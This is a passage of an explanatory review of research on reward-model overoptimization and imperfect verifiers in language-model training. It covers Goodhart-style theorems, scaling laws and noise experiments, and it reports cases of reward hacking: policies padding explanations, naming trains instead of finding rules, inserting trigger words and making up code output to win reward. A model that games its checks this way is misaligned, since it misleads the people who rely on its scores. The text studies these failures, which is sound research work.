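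In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two at 7 each, for a total utility of 16. As the system shifts resources towards the proxy, total utility can rise to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 each and the other two reach zero.

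Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that in some worlds the loss has no limit. Whatever minimum level of utility we accept, the robot can start from the acceptable state with the highest proxy score and still raise its score. It does this by giving up a little of an attribute the proxy omits and spending the freed resources on one it includes. The highest proxy scores therefore all belong to unacceptable states.

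The proof requires the set of feasible and acceptable states to be compact, which means roughly that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable. Otherwise, there might be no highest-scoring acceptable state to start from. The proof also requires that at least one ignored attribute can fall far enough, with every reduction freeing resources. The recommendation example does not meet this second condition, since pushing diversity below zero frees nothing, and the loss in that example stops at a modest level.

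An accuracy test can easily miss an omitted feature, though Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do not discuss such tests. If the medical model rarely invents clinical trials before training, a judge that does not check whether cited trials exist can still agree with doctors on nearly every answer.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) state this view for very capable AI in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe if it pursues almost any fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Specifying a safe objective would take an impractical amount of information about human preferences. Random behaviour is harmless, since a robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over, but a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random objective might rearrange the world to suit that objective. They also claim that limiting the agent's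 capabilities by the right amount both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

### Whether an optimizer reaches the errors

The theorems are much better evidence that some bad outputs outscore the good ones than that real optimizers produce such outputs often enough to matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot maximizes its proxy score, and Marklund and colleagues assume that the agent finds the best policy for its objective. Huang and colleagues do analyse a realistic optimizer, but their lower bound shows only that bad combinations of model and reward exist, not how common they are. In one of their experiments, on school-level mathematics problems, accuracy did rise and then fall as n increased.

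Under mild selection, ordinary accuracy does limit the error rate. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure how often a reward model misranks a pair of ordinary outputs. If one output in the pair comes from best-of-n instead, that error rate can grow by at most a factor of n. A reward model that misranks 0.1% of ordinary pairs therefore misranks at most 1% of the new pairs at n = 10. If it misranks 5% of ordinary pairs, the bound reaches 100% at n = 20 and no longer guarantees anything.

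Sriraman and Block also propose a variant in which the developer draws n samples and picks one at random from the top 1/M of them. The error grows by at most a factor of roughly M, however large n is. Yudkowsky sees this general kind of mild optimization as a possible answer to Goodhart's Curse, but warns that a search may find loopholes in any imperfect definition of "mild".

Reinforcement learning has no such cap, but it can reinforce only outputs that the policy samples. If an error has a probability of one in a trillion and a training run samples ten million outputs, the chance of sampling the error is about 1 in 100,000. Training can raise that chance by first rewarding outputs that partly resemble the error. A capable model might also work out what the verifier misses without finding it by chance. Some searches do find extremely rare errors, as with adversarial examples, which are inputs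 altered slightly until a classifier gets them wrong.

Even an optimizer that does reach the highest score may not do any harm. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has convincingly written out the exact conditions for Goodhart's Curse, and gives a case where maximizing the proxy works well. Suppose true quality and the proxy score are correlated normal variables, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a correlation of ρ, Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, derive

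average true quality of the selected output = ρ × average proxy score of the selected output

True quality is the correlation ρ times the proxy score, plus noise independent of the score. Selection depends only on the score, so the noise still averages zero among the selected outputs. With ρ = 0.5, best-of-1,000 selects outputs with an average score of 3.24 and an average true quality of 1.62. The score overstates quality by a factor of two, but further selection keeps improving quality.

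The optimizer's curse is likewise about disappointment, and a disappointing choice can still be the right one. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives figures for three options of unequal value. When neighbouring options differ in value by one standard deviation of the error, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, but the chooser still finds the best option 73% of the time. Yudkowsky's example with ten actions turns out so badly because the worst actions also have by far the noisiest estimates.

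*The reverse Goodhart problem*, a forum post, separates two claims that people often treat as one. The first is that maximizing a proxy achieves less of the true goal than maximizing the goal itself would, which is true by definition. The second is that true value eventually falls, which needs its own argument. For any proxy U and goal V where V does eventually fall, one can define another goal, 2U − V, that rises faster and faster as U increases. A commenter objects that this other goal is defined using the proxy, whereas if a proxy merely correlated with a goal in past cases, there is no reason to expect the correlation to last. The objection is reasonable, but it makes the outcome depend on why the proxy and the goal were correlated.

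El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that whether heavy optimization is useless or harmful depends on how common extreme errors are. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a benign case, in which the proxy no longer correlates with the goal among the highest scores, but the goal still approaches its maximum.

Reddy and Karmakar take the broadest form of this view, arguing that only exact checks, such as proof checkers, program execution and the rules of a game, remain reliable under optimization. They claim that every substitute, whether a human rater, a reward model or an AI judge, fails when optimization is strong enough. Their own experiments give mixed support for this claim.

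In the first test, a learned verifier selected short programs from a small set of possibilities. The true quality of its selections peaked at about n = 512 samples and had dropped to 0.10 by n = 2,048, where an exact check reached 0.83. In a larger test with about ten billion possible programs, the quality of a similarly simple verifier's selections levelled off instead of collapsing. A stronger learned verifier's selections were still improving at n = 4,096, the highest value tested, although their quality had fallen from 94% to 59% of what an exact check achieved. The claim that a verifier will fail under enough optimization pressure is also hard to refute, because a verifier that holds up at one level might always fail at the next.

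Reddy and Karmakar found that AI judges that read code without running it can make errors that a deliberate attack fails to exploit. On 13% of the problems they counted as informative, at least one of 32 ordinary samples was a program that the judge scored at 0.8 or higher but whose true score was 0.2 or lower. Yet when a language model tried to raise the judge's score over four revisions, seeing the score after each one, the score fell from 0.68 to 0.57. In another experiment, GRPO training against a different verifier, a fixed reward model, did far more damage. The proxy score kept rising while the true reward, which they measured by running the code, fell by 90%.

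## The view that accuracy falls gradually and predictably

Supporters of this view expect true quality to rise, level off and then decline along a smooth curve as optimization continues. If they are right, a developer can measure the early part of the curve, predict where quality will peak and stop optimizing there. The evidence comes from two kinds of experiment. In the first, researchers optimize outputs against a learned reward model and track their true quality. In the second, they flip some of a verifier's verdicts at random and measure how much a policy still learns.

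### The experiment with a gold reward model

Tracing such a curve takes many quality ratings, and human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a model's ratings instead. Their "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from the project that produced InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. They defined true quality as this model's score, and in each of 100,000 pairs of answers they labeled the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

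They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The gold model scored the results but was not used in the optimization. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Two short formulas describe the gold score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, and let R be the gain in gold score, in standard deviations:

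best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between methods and between proxies. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, it behaves like an ordinary distance. During reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

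Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This is the strongest evidence that the loss is predictable, because they made the forecast before collecting the new results.

### Where the curves peak

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak comes at

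d = a / (2b), with a gain of a² / (4b)

The gain is back to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak comes at

d = e^(a/b − 1), with a gain of b × d

Here the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence.

Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.2 for some reward model under best-of-n. The formula gives:

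| Samples n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The gain peaks at about 1,400 samples. Drawing 60,000 loses 7% of it, and the gain would not vanish until about 200 billion samples.

A developer can also use the formula to plan how many samples to draw. Dividing the gain by d gives a − bd, a straight line, so two measurements are enough to estimate both constants. In this example, the developer could have experts rate ordinary answers, the best of 10 and the best of 100, and then calculate where the gain will peak. The result is sensitive to rating errors. If the experts overrate the best-of-100 answers by 0.05, the predicted peak moves from 1,400 samples to about 14,000. But the curve is so flat near its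 peak that using 14,000 samples would reduce the gain by only about 3%.

A predictable loss can still be large. If b is 0.4 instead of 0.2, the peak comes at about 12 samples, and best-of-60,000 returns answers 0.84 standard deviations worse than ordinary ones. The developer also needs ratings of true quality to make any forecast. Gao and colleagues found no formula that fitted the proxy scores well, and a developer can't tell from a rising proxy score which side of the peak a policy is on.

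### What the two constants stand for

The constant a measures how much true quality initially rises per unit of distance, and b measures how quickly that rate falls as distance grows. In the formula for reinforcement learning, a is exactly the gain at d = 1, since the logarithm of 1 is zero. That formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold for very small distances.

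Gao and colleagues link a to regressional Goodhart. The proxy score rises roughly in a straight line with d, and the amount by which a falls short of that line's slope can be read as the share of optimization that selects for noise. Independent, normally distributed noise never makes quality fall, so the decline must have another cause. Gao and colleagues think it is mostly extremal Goodhart, which they link to b. This is a plausible reading of the constants, but they did not test the two mechanisms separately.

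The smooth curve is also an average over many questions, so it can be predictable even when individual answers are not. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a small proxy returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned an answer about tornadoes with a negative gold score, and best-of-30,000 returned one about potholes, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge. The pothole answer's score also shows that the gold model's scores don't quite match a person's judgment.

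### What moves the peak

Larger proxies were more robust. Both best-of-n constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, the constant a stayed about the same and b fell as the proxy grew, so the peak came later and was higher. A developer could use such trends to forecast results for a reward model of a new size. Two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters were barely better than chance and did not fit the trends, and Gao and colleagues left them out.

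More preference data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many distinct comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and amount of training data, but they found only weak evidence for this. If it were true, developers could use a test on ordinary outputs to compare how robust reward models are to optimization.

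Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. The policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than the smaller one and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is some evidence against the idea that stronger models automatically exploit a reward model more. However, the comparison covers only two sizes, and models in use in 2026 are far more capable than either.

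The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, with or without a KL penalty in the reward, so adding the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings.

The experiment measures quality against a synthetic standard, the gold model. This is the same type of model as the proxies, and they may share blind spots that people do not have. The setup also leaves out errors in human ratings, such as when raters prefer an answer that only looks right. The trends may not hold for policies strong enough to manipulate a reward model on purpose.

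### Later scaling laws

Many developers now train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The best-known method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It relies on the fact that, when reward is traded off against a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Conversely, any policy implies a reward for each answer, based on the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's new probability to its original one. DPO adjusts the policy until these implied rewards agree with people's choices.

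In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that these algorithms overoptimize too. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three of the algorithms (DPO, IPO and SLiC) and seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. As KL divergence increased, the models' win rate rose and then fell. With weak penalties, models often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data.

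The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore support a smooth rise and fall more firmly than they support either formula.

Policy size did matter in this experiment. The smallest models moved furthest from their starting point and began to decline almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. This may not contradict the earlier result, because a model trained with DPO serves as both policy and reward model, and Gao and colleagues had also found that larger reward models were more robust.

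Rafailov and colleagues also measured how often the implied rewards ranked pairs of answers the way people did. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy was almost unrelated to the quality of the summaries. For IPO, the two were weakly related, but the relation disappeared when they compared only models of the same size. Overoptimization can follow a regular curve even when ordinary accuracy is a poor predictor of the policy's quality.

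Neither study worked out how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit. They assume that the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If people have made M comparisons, a share p of all answers is relevant to a given question, and the policy may move by at most K nats, then

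gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

The best of m independent normal draws is better than average by about σ × √(2 log m). Each of the two limits caps m. Choosing the best of n answers uses about log n nats, so a limit of K nats allows a choice among roughly e^K answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the data contain no information about the rest.

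Optimization beyond about log(pM) nats brings no further benefit. Doubling the preference data raises that limit by only log 2, or 0.69 nats, which is enough to double n. The maximum gain grows very slowly, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the square root of log M by 40%.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that each reached with best-of-n, for n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks. A curve based on log M explained 99.0%, so the exact shape remains uncertain for that proxy, but one based on M itself explained only 57%. The pattern persisted when they added noise that changed a third of the preference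 labels.

This law estimates the height of the peak but not the damage beyond it. Aouad and colleagues located each peak with gold scores, which a real developer does not have. They also selected from or reweighted a fixed set of answers instead of training a policy, so the results do not cover answers that the original model would almost never write.

### Why random errors mostly slow learning

The other argument that accuracy falls gradually and predictably applies to verifiers whose errors are random, meaning that the probability of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. The Rogan–Gladen correction requires the same condition. When it holds, error rates measured on ordinary outputs remain valid for optimized ones, and the only question is whether a policy can learn from such a verifier.

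Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the answer depends on one number:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

J, or Youden's index, is the share of correct answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. It is also the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula. The medical judge, with both error rates at 5%, has a J of 0.9. A judge that accepts everything has a J of zero, as does one that decides by coin toss.

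To see why J matters, consider a policy that answers one question many times under GRPO:

1. A correct answer receives an average reward of 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong one receives an average reward equal to the false positive rate. The difference is J.
2. Converting rewards to advantages divides this difference by the standard deviation of the rewards, s, so correct answers have an average advantage J/s higher than wrong ones.
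3. If w is the share of wrong answers, the updates change it at a rate of

−(learning rate) × (J/s) × w² × (1 − w)²

Every factor in this expression except J is positive, and the expression has a minus sign in front. The share of wrong answers therefore shrinks if J is positive, has no tendency to change if J is zero, and grows until wrong answers dominate if J is negative. The last two factors make learning slow when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

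For example, suppose half the answers are correct and both error rates are 20%. Then J is 0.6 and s is 0.5, so the advantage gap is 1.2. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 2, so the policy learns at 60% of full speed. Rad and colleagues summarize the theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors change how fast a policy improves but not where it ends up, as long as J is positive.

The researchers tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. Unit tests determined which programs were correct, and the researchers then flipped some of these verdicts at random. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

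| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved in every run with a positive J and collapsed when J was slightly negative. In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives, and the formula suggests why. On a question the model gets right 12.8% of the time, the advantage gap is 1.56 if all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 if they are all false positives. Most answers are wrong at this stage, so frequent false positives add a lot of variation to the rewards, which raises s. Late in training, when most answers are correct, false negatives do more harm.

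The experiment supports the claim about direction better than the claim about the final result. Training stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisy runs were still behind, so nobody knows whether they would have caught up. Training with a KL penalty is an exception in the theory. A weaker reward signal moves the policy less far against the penalty, so errors also lower the final accuracy.

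### How much random error a policy tolerates

Some models have learned from very noisy rewards. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed every reward on randomly chosen questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones 0. With accurate rewards, the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of questions reversed, it still reached 72.02%. At 50%, where the rewards carry no information, training collapsed.

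This result is remarkable because a reversal rate of 40% corresponds to a J of only 0.2. But another experiment in the same paper suggests that much of the improvement did not depend on information from the verifier. Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using phrases such as "first I need to", without checking its answers, and its accuracy reached 70.21%. It later fell because the model kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space for an answer. They conclude that the model had already learned to reason before this training and mainly needed encouragement to do so. If rewarding a few phrases works nearly as well as rewarding correct answers, tolerance of noisy rewards on this task is weak evidence about how accurate a verifier needs to be when a model has to learn something new.

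Results from other models are similar. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, which was weaker at reasoning, tolerated noise poorly, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed when 30% of rewards were reversed. At that noise level J is 0.4, and the theory predicts only slower learning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise found that tolerance depends on how good a model already is at the task, and that some models improved even with purely random rewards.

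Wrong reference answers can harm training. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), researchers replaced correct reference answers with the model's own most common wrong answers. Qwen models still improved on new problems even when almost all the training answers were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards in training but did worse on new problems, which suggests that they had learned the wrong answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable losses when 20–30% of labels are wrong and finds no safe level of noise.

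Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) give the most careful estimates for code in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, with 16 programs per problem in each round. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. With probability q, they reversed the test results for the whole group of programs, which turned every advantage into its negative. The average advantage is therefore its normal value multiplied by 1 − 2q, which is again J.

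The table compares the highest validation scores in the noisy runs with those in clean runs, which averaged 0.900 out of 1:

| Groups reversed | J | Difference from clean training (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | −0.6 | −2.6 to +1.4 |
| 20% | 0.6 | −0.4 | −2.0 to +1.2 |
| 30% | 0.4 | −2.1 | −3.7 to −0.4 |
| 40% | 0.2 | −8.3 | −13.7 to −3.0 |
| 50% | 0.0 | −30.1 | −48.1 to −12.2 |

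A run's highest score can overstate its performance, so Plesner and colleagues also compared the runs at two fixed points late in training. The average loss was under 1 point with up to 20% of groups reversed and about 2 points with 30%. The interval at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate loss at that level. The intervals reflect only differences between training runs on the same 90 validation problems, so results on other problems could vary more.

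Even at 50%, the model did better than its score of 0.487 before training. The researchers had left one part of the reward intact, a penalty for answers without a proper code block, and the model could still learn from it.

J does not capture everything about random errors. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of results for individual programs instead of whole groups, J was again 0.8, but the peak score fell by 3 to 5 points. Reversing a whole group keeps the distances between its programs intact, while reversing individual results mixes up their order. (Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs. Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite, that errors on individual answers would hardly matter.)

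Two more runs used real AI judges, which read each program and predicted whether it would pass its tests. Trained with a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-8B peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 from clean training. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked early at 0.704 and then declined to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave it kept rising. Both judges recognized more than 90% of the correct programs from the policy they trained, but the smaller judge had lower precision.

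The smaller judge's run ended well below the runs with 40% of groups reversed, whose peaks averaged 0.817. Each judge had only one run, and Plesner and colleagues caution that the comparison does not isolate the cause. Still, the pattern is consistent with overoptimization, and random noise cannot produce it in the same way. A policy gains by switching from one kind of wrong program to another only if the judge accepts some kinds more readily than others, as real judges do.

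## The view that the kind of error matters more than the rate

On this view, a verifier's errors do serious harm only if the policy can find and repeat them. A single accuracy figure can therefore overstate or understate how useful a verifier is for training. A verifier that is right 99% of the time can ruin a policy if the outputs it gets wrong share a feature that is easy to reproduce, while one that rejects half of all correct answers at random can still train a good policy.

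### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

With random errors, the probability of a mistake depends only on whether the output is correct. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* calls an error systematic if its probability also depends on something else about the question or the output, such as the topic, the format or a particular word. The false positive rate stays constant throughout training if the errors are random, but it can change a great deal if they are systematic, because the policy can learn to trigger or avoid them.

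Exploitable errors are false positives that training can reinforce. They are systematic, but many systematic errors are not exploitable. A false negative earns no reward, so the policy can only learn to avoid it. Some false positives have triggers that the policy never produces. If the answer key is wrong for one question, the policy may learn that wrong answer, but doing so doesn't help it earn rewards on other questions.

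Suppose a policy answers a question correctly half the time, and 10% of its wrong answers contain the phrase "studies confirm". Two verifiers accept every correct answer. The random verifier also accepts each wrong answer with a probability of 10%, while the phrase verifier accepts exactly those wrong answers that contain the phrase. Both have an accuracy of 95% and a false positive rate of 10%. In a large group of answers, GRPO gives these average advantages:

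| Answer | Share before training | Random verifier | Phrase verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | +0.90 | +0.90 |
| Wrong, with the phrase | 5% | −0.90 | +0.90 |
| Wrong, without the phrase | 45% | −0.90 | −1.11 |

For simplicity, this example assumes that the probabilities of answers with the same average advantage grow or shrink at the same rate. With the random verifier, correct answers become more likely relative to wrong ones until nearly every answer is correct. With the phrase verifier, correct answers and wrong answers with the phrase grow at the same rate, so their ratio stays at ten to one. The policy ends up 91% correct, and the verifier's false positive rate rises from 10% to 100%.

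The difference is larger on hard questions. If the policy starts out correct only 2% of the time, the random verifier still eventually leads it to the correct answer, but the phrase verifier leaves it correct 17% of the time. A real policy might do even worse, because the phrase works on every question, while the policy has to work out each correct answer separately.

### Injected errors in arithmetic

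*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers (for example, 481.869 + 519.413 + 776.7711 − 734.133). A program can check such answers perfectly, which made it possible to add chosen errors to a perfect verifier and track true accuracy throughout. The table shows how often each model solved new problems on the first attempt.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
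|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and false negatives mostly delayed learning, although OLMo reached only about 80% when the verifier randomly rejected half of the correct answers. Systematic false positives caused either a plateau, where accuracy stops rising too early, or a collapse. When the verifier accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. From then on, nearly every answer received the same reward, which left the model little to learn from.

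The two keywords had such different effects because each led policies to answer in a different style. Policies rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of their usual working, which stayed mostly correct. Policies rewarded for "python" began to write Python-like code that was never run, and then made up its output.

The verifier's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes well. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it started with fewer false positives than before, but the policies ended up worse. This is probably because a one-sided error pushes all of a policy's answers too high or too low. In another experiment, the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, so its false negative rate started near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector, and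 both then learned arithmetic.

The same flaw can also be harmless to a different policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect. How consistently the verifier makes the error also matters. When it accepted outputs with "python" only half the time, the policies did not exploit the error and learned almost normally.

### A trigger's frequency and its advantage

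To find out which triggers do damage, the researchers measured the *conditional advantage* of a phrase. They computed every output's GRPO advantage with a perfect verifier, then averaged it over the outputs that contained the phrase. The result is positive if outputs with the phrase tend to be better than others and negative if worse. They then did 51 training runs, each against a verifier that accepted any output with a particular three-word phrase. Each phrase occurred in 5–15% of the model's ordinary outputs.

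Gupta and Joshi summarize the result as a product: the loss of accuracy follows the trigger's conditional advantage times its initial frequency. Here is that product for a common and a rarer phrase that both tended to appear in worse outputs:

- "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of outputs and had a conditional advantage of −0.13, so the product is 0.128 × (−0.13) = −0.017. The policy learned to repeat its instructions instead of answering, and its true reward ended at 0.02 out of 1.
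- "Let me verify" appeared in 5.9% of outputs and had a conditional advantage of −0.14, so the product is 0.059 × (−0.14) = −0.008. The policy stopped using the phrase, and its true reward ended at 0.89, about the same as with a perfect verifier.

The product ranks these two phrases correctly, but the damage is not proportional to it. Doubling the product took the policy from no visible loss to almost total loss. Phrases with a positive product also did harm, with "to the result" (+0.033) and "add the first" (+0.011) leading to plateaus at 0.68 and 0.72. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* names frequency and conditional advantage as the two main factors but does not multiply them. Its results fit a rougher rule, in which common triggers tied to bad answers cause collapse, rarer ones tied to bad answers die out, and triggers tied to good answers cause a plateau.

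It is slightly surprising that any trigger dies out, since the verifier rewards every output that contains it. A plausible explanation is competition from correct answers without the phrase, which earn the same reward and soon become far more common.

### An exact check of the wrong property

A checker can also have exploitable errors without ever making a mistake about what it tests. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied puzzles that describe a set of trains and label each one eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The checker runs the rule and tests whether it gives every train the right label. A model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule.

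To catch this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and ran the same answer again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names does not. They then trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one against the original checker and the other against the renaming version.

For the first 250 steps or so, both checkers gave the first copy about the same reward. After that, the reward from the original checker kept rising while the reward under renaming stalled, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. The gap stayed near zero for the copy trained with renaming. A test on outputs from the first half of training would have found hardly any false positives in the original checker.

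Some released models take the same shortcut. On the 250 hardest puzzles, GPT-5 nano passed the original checker but failed under renaming 184 times, and GPT-5 did so once. GPT-4o and several other models that probably had no reinforcement learning of this kind never did. This comparison is weaker evidence than the training experiment because Helff and colleagues had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

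### Verifiers measured against an exact true reward

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares several realistic verifiers on a task where a program can calculate true quality exactly. A set of rules decides whether to allow or block an AI agent's action, based on features such as the user's role and the destination of the data. A language model then explains the decision by naming the features responsible for it. Only 124,416 combinations of features exist, so the program can try them all and find every minimal set that is enough to determine the decision.

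Precision here is the share of the named features that belong to at least one minimal set. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the explanation names, for whichever set it covers best. Apart from penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision,

true reward = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One explanation from late in training named eight features, of which three mattered. Its precision was 3/8 and its recall was 1, for a true reward of 0.55. A verifier called the sufficiency proxy, which checks only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision, gave it 1.00. A sufficient set stays sufficient when irrelevant features are added, so this verifier cannot detect padding.

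Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each verifier's *selection error* on prepared explanations. They took pairs with different true rewards and counted how often the verifier gave the worse explanation the higher score, with a tie counting as half. A perfect verifier has a selection error of 0, and a coin toss has one of 0.5. They also recorded whether the verifier's scores were too high or too low on average. They then trained Qwen3-4B against each verifier for 150 steps, from a starting true reward of 0.731:

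| Verifier | Selection error | Average score minus true reward | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| AI judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |
| Exact, but with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Random misreading of 15% of features | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Sufficiency proxy | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Outcome-only check | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |

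Two figures in the last column come from two runs. In the first run with the sufficiency proxy, the policy padded its explanations. The proxy score was 0.940 on new cases, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

The outcome-only check tests only whether the explanation states the right decision. Nearly every explanation did so from the start, so in 137 of the 150 steps all the rewards in the group were equal and the policy learned nothing from them. The verifier with a missing rule gave scores far below the true ones during training, but it ranked explanations well enough not to harm training.

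The AI judge did no measurable harm either, as its selection error had suggested. Its scores were well above the true reward early in training, so the researchers had expected exploitation. But this judge only had to identify which features an explanation named, and the result comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about judges that rate overall quality.

In these runs, random misreading did about as much damage as the sufficiency proxy at nearly the same selection error, which counts somewhat against the view that the kind of error matters more than the rate. A second set of runs, with new software and a second model, supports the view better. In a closely matched pair of those runs, random misreading at 15% lowered true reward by only 0.01–0.02, while the sufficiency proxy lowered it by 0.08–0.09.

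The second set also confirmed the direction of the main result. The sufficiency proxy reduced true reward in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven, and the policies again padded their explanations. The loss was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218 originally, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference. A formula that predicted damage from selection error had fitted the original runs well, but its constants did not hold for the second set.

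### What the wider literature supports

After reviewing 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion: "Structure decides the regime; rate decides the cost within it." By structure they mean whether an error is random, exploitable, or systematic in a way the policy cannot trigger. Random errors mostly slow learning. Exploitable errors tend to produce a plateau or a collapse. Systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger either erode accuracy gradually or have a limited effect.

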